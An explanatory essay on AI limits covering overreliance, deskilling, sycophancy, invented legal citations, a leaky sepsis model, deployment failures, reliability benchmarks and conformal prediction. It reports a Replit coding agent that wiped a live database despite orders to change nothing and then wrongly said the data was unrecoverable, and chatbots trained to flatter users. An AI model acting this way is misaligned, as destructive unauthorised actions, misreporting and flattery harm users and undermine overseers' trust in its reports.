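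If AI reached a lasting limit, open models would catch up with the leading closed ones, and anyone could download a system as capable as the best. Closed developers' refusals and monitoring would then protect very little. Software repairs, however, would last longer. As things stand, next year's stronger models may find flaws that this year's missed. If models stopped improving, defenders could fix the flaws the best ones can find and then concentrate on new code.

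### Defences that don't depend on which claim is true

Hacking remains a danger under all three claims, so repairing software and getting the repairs installed stays valuable. Models are also well suited to the work. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found a serious memory flaw in Firefox after twenty minutes and drafted a fix, which people then checked. If models struggle to combine steps, that helps defenders, who can stop a multi-step attack by blocking any one of the steps it needs. The attacks on recent Firefox versions all depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed in its next release after Ament and colleagues reported it.

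DNA screening also keeps its value, since a trained person can supply whatever laboratory skill the model lacks. Mail filters and phone calls to confirm payments remain useful too, because there would not be much less fraud if the skeptics' claims were correct. Filtering hazardous biology out of training data would be even more valuable if models can only interpolate, because they would then be less able to work out the missing parts. The value of refusals depends more on who controls the model. They are worth improving in closed models, above all for biology, but would do little to protect a clinic that is a month behind on its software updates from attackers running a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3.

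## What happens when people trust a system more than it deserves?

Overreliance means trusting a system's output more than its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. Suppose a program reads 97% of chest scans correctly but only half of those from patients with metal implants. It would be reasonable for a radiologist to accept its readings for most patients, but reckless to do so for those with implants. This overreliance can harm patients even though nobody intends harm and the program is nowhere near AGI.

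Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, is one cause of overreliance. For example, a radiologist may accept a program's reading of a scan and overlook a shadow she would have noticed unprompted. She may also lose skill, so that after a year of help she reads scans worse without the program than she did before using it. Emotional dependence is a separate problem, since a person can need a chatbot's company while knowing that its answers are often wrong.

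### Why users can't see the limit

We judge expertise partly by how people talk. Someone who discusses a tax treaty fluently has usually studied tax. Language models write just as well when they are wrong, so their fluency is not a reliable sign of expertise. In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated how often language models' answers were correct. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

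If the skeptics are right, overtrust is a bigger problem, because each of their claims implies that the system will fail in ways that are easy to miss. It may give a confident but wrong answer to an unfamiliar case, write a convincing report that doesn't match the facts, or go wrong on a long task only after a busy person has stopped checking. Users who have learned to trust the system on tasks it does well keep trusting it on tasks it does badly.

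Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues observed people trusting a system too much in a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants with the model completed 12% more work than those without it, and graders rated their work about 40% higher. But on a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, consultants with the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. Today's models may well solve that problem, but the experiment still shows how people behave when they can't tell that a task is beyond the system.

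Overreliance should worry a convinced skeptic more than someone who expects AGI soon. If AI has a lasting limit, people will spend decades guessing which tasks are beyond it. An AI system that matched capable people at nearly everything would have fewer weaknesses, though its users would still have to ask whether it shared their aims.

### Experts with bad advice, and with good advice

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

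Teaching people about AI's faults doesn't seem to be enough to stop them from trusting it too much. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using language models critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Those who received sound advice scored 85%, and those who received advice with planted errors in three of the cases scored 73%. The trial was small, but it's hard to blame the drop on doctors not knowing what chatbots get wrong.

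Doctors also ignore good advice. In a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, barely better than the 74% for doctors with only their usual references. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments the same year. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better performer, human or AI, working alone. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than both, perhaps because those people could tell when to overrule it. If so, human review is a weaker safeguard for tasks that systems do better than their reviewers.

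### Does help erode skill?

The most often cited evidence is a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025, of doctors who search the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the design. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the video. The researchers compared procedures done without the software in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that overreliance might be part of the explanation.

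The fall might not be due to the software, since nobody randomly assigned doctors to use it or go without. A change in the mix of patients or in the season could have produced some of the fall.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 procedures, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients at the start, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% after losing it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that the less experienced group had neither gained nor lost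 between the start and the end.

A modest loss of skill would fit both studies, so they conflict less than the headlines suggest. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma after the change were 0.69 times the earlier odds, with a plausible range of 0.53 to 0.89. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the ratio was 0.93, with a range of 0.76 to 1.12. The Norwegian measure left out the smallest growths, which are the easiest to miss, and the software had never helped the experienced doctors much, so they may not have come to rely on it. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Doctors could plausibly lose skill within months, but the Polish figures don't establish that they do.

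### A better system and a relaxed user

Overreliance can do damage even if nobody loses any skill. Suppose a system errs in 10% of cases and its user catches 80% of the errors, so 2% of cases go wrong. The developer then cuts the error rate to 1%. The user now rarely sees an error, relaxes, and catches only 10% of them, so 0.9% of cases go wrong. If the user had kept catching 80%, only 0.2% would have gone wrong.

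| Situation | Cases in which the system errs | Share of errors the user catches | Cases that go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 10% | 80% | 2% |
| Improved version | 1% | 10% | 0.9% |
| Improved version, conditions change | 10% | 10% | 9% |

The improvement more than halves the harm as long as conditions hold. If conditions change and the error rate returns to 10%, 9% of cases go wrong, four and a half times as many as before the improvement. With a user this relaxed, any error rate above about 2.2% does more harm than the early version did.

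The improved version can still be the better choice on average. If the changed conditions apply to fewer than about 14% of cases, it gets fewer than 2% wrong overall. But those errors would come close together, perhaps within one month at a hospital that has just started treating a different group of patients.

A 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues suggests that people miss more when there is less to find. They asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures, and people missed 16% of the tools when one picture in ten contained a tool and 30% when one in a hundred did. If people checking a system's work missed errors at those rates, the share of cases going wrong would fall from 1.6% to 0.3% as errors dropped from one case in ten to one in a hundred. It would then jump to 3% if errors became as common as before while people still missed 30% of them. This is the same pattern as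 in the table but milder, and searching pictures for tools is only a rough stand-in for checking a legal brief.

The table also shows that counting discovered mistakes can overstate how much safer a system has become. Users catch an error in 8% of cases with the early version and 0.1% with the improved version, an eightyfold drop, but the rate of undiscovered errors only halves.

### Invented citations

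Court filings are one of the few places where someone counts the mistakes. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them $5,000, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of such cases.

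The database held 2,334 cases by late November 2026, and Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that new cases are arriving more slowly. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He credits the slowdown largely to better models and thinks the total is small, all things considered. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, points out that most of the people involved were representing themselves. They often have no lawyer to turn to, so without a chatbot they may have no help at all.

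Charlotin is probably right about wholly invented cases. Anyone can look up a case name, and software can do it before the document reaches the judge. But his database mostly records errors that a court noticed, so we can't tell from a 19% fall between the first and third quarters how many errors courts missed. A false account of a real case is much harder to notice, because the cited case exists.

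A lawyer trusted AI more than it deserved in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case that Brinsa (2026) describes in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. When told that quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and Brinsa adds that the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. Specialized research tools don't remove the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article in which tools that look up real legal documents before answering still gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. Newer versions may do better.

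### Flattery

Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and people like to hear that they are right. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. Training on such ratings teaches models to flatter, which researchers call sycophancy. It encourages overreliance because users have little reason to check the answers of a chatbot that keeps agreeing with them.

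*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In one experiment, about 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot ended up more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make up. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

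However, the researchers instructed the comparison chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, while staying polite. The difference between the groups therefore combines the effects of flattery and criticism, and a neutral chatbot might have left people somewhere in between.

Evidence on emotional dependence is weaker. In 2025 researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day reported being lonelier and more dependent on it, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

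On October 14, 2026, eight American states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) each sued OpenAI under consumer protection law. They allege that the company built ChatGPT to be agreeable in order to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and helped people plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa also accuses the company of giving dangerous medical advice and coaching people towards suicide. The states still have to prove these allegations.

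OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It wants rules for the whole industry rather than for one company. It also said that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, but that average is weak evidence about the heaviest users, who are the most likely to become dependent.

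### What too little trust costs

In medicine, distrusting AI on principle could be a serious mistake. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that simulates a panel of doctors. It chooses what to ask the patient, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results come in. On 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* reports that on more typical emergency cases the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

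If a physician's chance of being right on one of the hard cases doesn't depend on whether the system is right, then the system alone is right in 53% of cases (0.83 × 0.64) and the physician alone in 6% (0.17 × 0.36). A physician who always preferred her own diagnosis would be right in 36% of cases, and one who always deferred to the system would be right in 83%. One who overruled the system only when she was right and it was wrong would reach 89%. Compared with always deferring, overruling the system can therefore raise her accuracy by at most 6 percentage points, but doing so in the wrong cases can lower it by as much as 53.

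The study used simulated cases, and its physicians were generalists working alone, without the specialists they could normally consult. It didn't measure whether any patient got better. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to test the system with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where it will help sort people in emergency waiting rooms. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that researchers at the same hospital and Harvard had already found that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on the records of real emergency patients. Even if AI never becomes general, ignoring these systems would leave some patients with the wrong diagnosis.

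### Helping people trust the right answers

Researchers in this area want people to rely on a system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. The simplest approach is to have the system express uncertainty. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a simulated AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect.

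Developers can also train models to decline questions they are likely to get wrong. In 2025 OpenAI compared two of its smaller models on a test of obscure facts. The older one answered almost every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one declined to answer 52% and got only 26% wrong, with almost as many right (22%). If the skeptics are right, though, a model's uncertainty estimates are least reliable on unfamiliar cases, where statistical rules for when a system should abstain can fail too.

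Training against flattery works, at least on the measures that developers use. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, partly as a result of training on users' thumbs-up ratings. When the company launched GPT-5 that August, it reported that flattering answers had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on a test designed to provoke them. The test didn't measure whether users made better decisions as a result. Because people prefer chatbots that flatter them, developers also have a commercial reason to stop this training early, so outside testers would be useful.

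Interface design affects how much people over-rely on AI systems, but not always in intuitive ways. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept a system's advice whether or not it was right. The same year, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that making people think first, for example by having them commit to an answer before they saw the system's, reduced overreliance compared with giving explanations. Participants liked these designs least, which makes them harder for companies to sell.

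The most direct remedy for the relaxed user in the table is to make errors more frequent. Airport security software inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage so that screeners keep looking. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced misses afterwards. A hospital could plant known errors in an AI system's output, as long as it removed them before they reached a patient. The hospital would also learn what share of errors its staff were catching, which it can't work out from the errors they report.

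Whether people keep their skills depends partly on how the system helps them. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved far more practice problems than students without one, but scored 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented the loss. These students were still learning the skill, so the result may not apply to doctors who already have theirs.

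Airline pilots are a closer comparison. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a simulator with the automation switched off. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but many struggled to keep track of where they were and to work out what to do when an instrument failed. Practice at handling the controls would miss part of what they had lost. A hospital whose doctors use AI to look for adenomas could switch the software off on randomly chosen days and compare detection rates over a year or two. The doctors would get regular practice without help, and the hospital would get better evidence about whether doctors lose skill than it would by comparing the three months before the software was introduced with the three months after.

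## What happens when a system is deployed beyond its competence?

An alert user can catch some of a system's mistakes. Many failures begin earlier, when a hospital or company uses a system for cases nobody has shown it can handle. Some of the best-documented examples involve quite simple software.

### A model that learned what doctors already knew

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and it contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before doctors notice it. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. Every few minutes, the model uses a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, and hospitals choose the score at which it alerts staff.

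Researchers usually grade such a model by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reported 0.63, based on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts on 18% of all patients. It caught only 183 patients whom doctors had failed to give antibiotics in time.

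Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had counted sepsis as starting when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. It had also used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and billing practices vary between hospitals. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognize sepsis, which was easy because its inputs included antibiotic orders.

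Statisticians call this label leakage, because information about the answer leaks into the inputs. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this leakage in 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They evaluated the model three times, each time excluding more of its late predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
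|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before doctors ordered a related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row is the relevant one for patients whose doctors haven't noticed anything yet. Since 4.9% of all patients developed sepsis, an alert at that stage identified sepsis about as well as picking a patient at random. Some of the decline is natural because earlier predictions are based on less information. But the middle row is a less fair test than it looks. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered something before the patient met the formal criteria, so that row still credits the model with much of the doctors' own work.

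The antibiotics input is available as soon as a doctor places the order, although Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute says it would not be available once the model was in use. Its availability made the fault harder to notice, because the model kept producing sensible scores in live use, but they came too late to help.

A poor predictor can still do some good. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, tested Epic's alerts in its emergency room and found that patients got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. Even a late alert may speed up treatment that a doctor was already considering. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had published evidence of benefits to patients.

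Epic also rebuilt the model in 2022 and let each hospital adjust it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. These fell only slightly when the analysis counted only scores from before the doctors' first order. So Epic largely repaired the leak, without any new kind of AI. But the same score still meant different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer than 60% of cases, and nothing on the screen would have shown why.

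### Other systems, similar mistakes

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) collects 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a product sold as AI or data-driven did harm because it didn't work. Some products were built for impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others were badly engineered, failed only after deployment, or never had the abilities the seller advertised. The collection can't show how common such failures are, but it does show how few safeguards there were against them. Idaho, for example, discarded two thirds of its records because of errors, then built a formula to set disability benefits from the rest. When people appealed, the officials hearing their cases said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the result.

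One case is the self-driving Uber that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The software wasn't designed to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and it discarded her earlier positions whenever the classification changed, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer drove, and the safety driver was looking at her phone. Raji and colleagues consider the missing safeguards more dangerous than the software's failure to recognize her.

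In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told it repeatedly to change nothing without permission, but it wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, then told him, wrongly, that the data could not be recovered. The agent was competent at writing software, where a mistake takes a few minutes to fix. But Lemkin's instruction existed only in the conversation, and the agent's password allowed it to delete everything. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones.

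In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Anthropic guessed that training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. Such willingness is useful in an assistant but can lose a shop money. Later that year, a version with newer models and required checks of prices and delivery times mostly stopped losing money.

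These failures have much the same cause. Somebody had evidence that the system worked under one set of conditions, gave it authority under another, and added no independent check to keep its errors from causing harm. Epic's evidence came from patients whom doctors had already started to treat, Uber designed its software on the assumption that pedestrians cross at crosswalks, and the two agents had learned to write code and to please users.

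Raji and colleagues argue that fear of losing control over AI presumes an industry that can already get systems to carry out any clearly stated objective, and that no such industry exists. Even if they are right, checking whether a product works is hard to separate from checking whether it has the right objective, as Epic's model shows. Its developers in effect asked it to predict when doctors would act, and it did so reasonably well. The mistake was in the choice of objective, which is the kind of mistake alignment researchers study.

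### What a system can do and what it does every time

The capability-reliability gap is Narayanan and Kapoor's term for the difference between what a system can do and what it does dependably. Most benchmarks measure capability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) is designed to measure reliability, using 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

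Suppose a model is right 97% of the time, independently on each try. In four tries, it has a better than 99.9999% chance of being right at least once, but only an 88.5% chance of being right all four times. A different model that also averages 97%, but always fails on the same 3% of questions, would score 97% on both measures. A large difference between the two measures indicates that the model has the ability but doesn't use it consistently.

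Kelly and colleagues found a difference of this kind. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try and succeeded at least once on every group of variants. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the five averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. One of the smaller models fell to 18.6%. Most of the wrong answers involved pictures, where longer reasoning helped far less than it did with text.

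These scores are lower than a model would get on easy questions in general, because each group began with a question that at least one of five models from spring 2026 got wrong at least once in four tries. The exam also has only single questions, without tools or long tasks, so it can't measure how often an agent would fail at a day's work.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects bought from freelancers, including architectural drawings, animations and data analysis, together with the client's brief and files. The projects had taken the freelancers 28.9 hours on average. An agent gets the same brief, and three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Of the agents' deliverables, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted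 files. In one typical failure, an agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

By November 2026 the best score was 41.3%, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports for Fable 5.2 at high effort. It reports about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score had risen from 2.5% within 13 months, so the earlier figure was not a sign of a lasting limit. Still, a client would reject well over half of the best agent's projects, and the index leaves out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team.

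Whether 41.3% is good enough depends on how hard the failures are to find. Mazeika and colleagues' evaluators needed 11 minutes per project on average, so a client could let an agent try first and hire a freelancer if the result was poor. But the evaluators had a freelancer's version to compare it with, and some failures, such as corrupted files, are easy to spot. As agents improve, the remaining faults will probably take longer to find. In a hospital there may be no deliverable to inspect, since a patient whose sepsis was missed looks like any other patient who didn't trigger an alert.

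### Do institutions hold unreliable systems back?

If institutions refuse to use AI systems until they are dependable, the systems' unreliability delays AI's benefits but does limited harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is roughly what happens where mistakes are costly. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on statistical methods that are decades old, and none used modern neural networks of the kind behind chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to safety concerns, often backed by regulators, and expect adoption in such work to remain slow.

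The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* imagines AI surpassing human ability within a few years, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked only at the most cautious. A hospital needs months to buy a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open a chatbot between two patients. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also points to the July 2025 update of Grok, the chatbot built into X, which the company released without testing. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and went offline briefly, but was soon answering millions of people's questions again.

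Official systems do spread slowly, but personal use spreads fast. The survey figures don't measure how much any doctor relied on the answers, and asking a chatbot about a drug's side effects is very different from letting it choose the drug. Even so, personal use bypasses the checks that Narayanan and Kapoor count on. A hospital that doesn't know its doctors are consulting a chatbot can't test it on the hospital's patients or keep a record of its mistakes.

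Epic's model fits neither account well. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute its failure to the difficulty of checking complex models, but it was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. They say cautious institutions prefer old, simple methods like this. Yet hundreds of hospitals installed the model before any outsider had published a thorough test. The procedures that slow down purchases can also delay a model's removal. Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

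Institutional caution gives hospitals some protection against unreliable systems, mostly the expensive and visible ones. If the skeptics are right that every system's competence has permanent limits, hospitals will also need tools that show where those limits are.

### A guarantee for familiar cases

The mathematician Vladimir Vovk and his colleagues developed one such tool, conformal prediction. It replaces a model's single answer with a list of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works with almost any model. For example, a clinic might have a model that gives a probability for each possible diagnosis, and want a list that misses the true one at most 10% of the time.

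1. Set aside 99 past patients whose diagnoses are known and whom the model did not train on. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each of them a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true diagnosis. If the model gave the true diagnosis 70%, the score is 0.3. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and find the threshold. With n calibration cases and an error target of α, it is the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Say it is 0.85.
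4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis that would have a score of 0.85 or less. Those are the diagnoses to which the model gives at least 15%.

The guarantee is that

P(the true diagnosis is on the list) ≥ 1 − α = 0.9

To prove this, we rank the new patient's score, which nobody knows yet, together with the other 99 from smallest to largest. If the 100 patients are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100, ignoring ties. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. When it is, it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score, so the true diagnosis makes the list.

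This argument holds even if the model is bad or doesn't understand medicine. A bad model just produces long lists. This makes the method attractive to someone who doubts that models understand anything.

However, the 90% is an average. If nine patients in ten have ordinary complaints and the list is right for 95% of them, it can be right for only 45% of the rest and still meet the target, since 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.9. The rate also depends on which calibration cases happen to be chosen. With 99 of them, a clinic's actual rate will typically be about three percentage points above or below 90%.

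Distribution shift does more damage, because it breaks the assumption of exchangeability. Suppose the clinic shares its model with a second clinic, where a fifth of the patients have a tropical disease that was rare among the calibration cases, and the list includes the right diagnosis for only 30% of them. If the method still works for everyone else, the overall rate is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

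The error rate has gone from 10% to 22%, but doctors at the second clinic would see lists that looked the same as before. More calibration cases from the first clinic wouldn't help. The guarantee stops holding when a clinic's patients are unlike earlier ones, which is when the clinic most needs it.

Statisticians have found partial repairs. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new patients. This works only if the clinic knows how the mix of patients has changed and the same symptoms still point to the same diseases. Weighting can't help with a disease that is absent from the calibration cases. In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed loosening the threshold after every miss and tightening it slightly after every success. Over a long run this brings the error rate to the target, however the patients change.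 But the clinic must learn the true diagnosis soon after each prediction, and the misdiagnoses that trigger the adjustment have already harmed patients.

### Noticing an unfamiliar case

A hospital that can't prevent a shift can try to notice it, most easily by watching for changes across many cases. When Covid-19 reached American hospitals in 2020, fever became a less reliable sign of bacterial infection. At 24 hospitals, the share of patients who set off an Epic sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% within weeks, an increase that anyone monitoring the alerts could see without understanding the virus. The University of Michigan's hospital switched its alerts off that April.

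Smaller changes take longer to detect. If a warning sign normally appears in 5% of patients and the true rate doubles, a hospital with 140 patients a week will see it in about 14 instead of 7, which stands out from ordinary variation. A clinic with 20 patients a week would need seven weeks to gather the same evidence.

Recognizing that a single case is unfamiliar is harder. One method is to train a second model to estimate how typical each input is of the training data, then flag the atypical ones. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues tested this in 2019 with models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher typicality scores to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs they had been trained on, apparently because the house-number pictures are smooth and simple. Later methods do better on many benchmarks, but each relies on an assumption about how unfamiliar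 cases will differ from familiar ones.

People often ask a language model the same question several times and rightly become suspicious if the answers vary, but consistent answers are only weak evidence that the model is right. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on several versions of a graduate economics exam. Adding irrelevant details to the problems cut accuracy from 55% to 44%, but the models' consistency over five attempts stayed at about 0.87, where 1 means that the answer never changed. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested models on the rotated symbols that opticians use. In its fast mode, Gemini gave identical symbols identical labels on 96% of charts, but read only 43% correctly.

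A system that detects signs of trouble can abstain and pass the case to a person. In 2020, Amita Kamath and colleagues tested how well this works when the questions change. They trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia articles, then mixed in questions from other sources. When the model used its own confidence to decide which questions to answer, it could answer only 48% of them while staying 80% accurate. Training a separate program to make that decision, using some unfamiliar questions from a source other than the one in the test, raised the share to 56%, which still leaves 44% of the questions to people.

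Better reasoning doesn't necessarily improve a model's judgment about when not to answer. In 2025, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on questions that have no good answer, for example because a necessary fact is missing. Training models to reason made them about 24% worse at abstaining, on average. Developers have since released much stronger models, but they train them by rewarding right answers on problems that have one, which teaches the models little about problems that don't.

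Abstention can also be unfair. Erik Jones and colleagues found in 2021 that letting an image classifier skip its least confident cases can raise its overall accuracy while lowering it for some groups of people. The classifier was confident in its wrong answers about those groups, so it skipped their easy cases and kept the hard ones. A hospital would have to check the effect on each group of patients separately.

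If the skeptics are right, research on distribution shift and abstention becomes more valuable, because unfamiliar cases would go on causing failures for decades and existing methods catch only some of them.

### Tests, incident reports and audits

The cheapest test is for the hospital to record a system's predictions without showing them to doctors, then compare them with what happened. For a sepsis model, the hospital should count only predictions made before a doctor's first order, set its own alert threshold, and decide whether to score the model by patient or by prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that Epic's newer model has an AUROC of 0.86 when each patient counts once and 0.62 when each prediction does. The second figure is closer to what a nurse answering the alerts would experience. Wong and colleagues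 calculate that staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who will develop sepsis in the next 12 hours.

Paige Nong and colleagues reported in 2025 that about two thirds of American hospitals used predictive models, but only 61% of those had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients. A small hospital may have nobody who could run such a check, so shared testing services and free software would probably prevent more harm than another method for measuring uncertainty.

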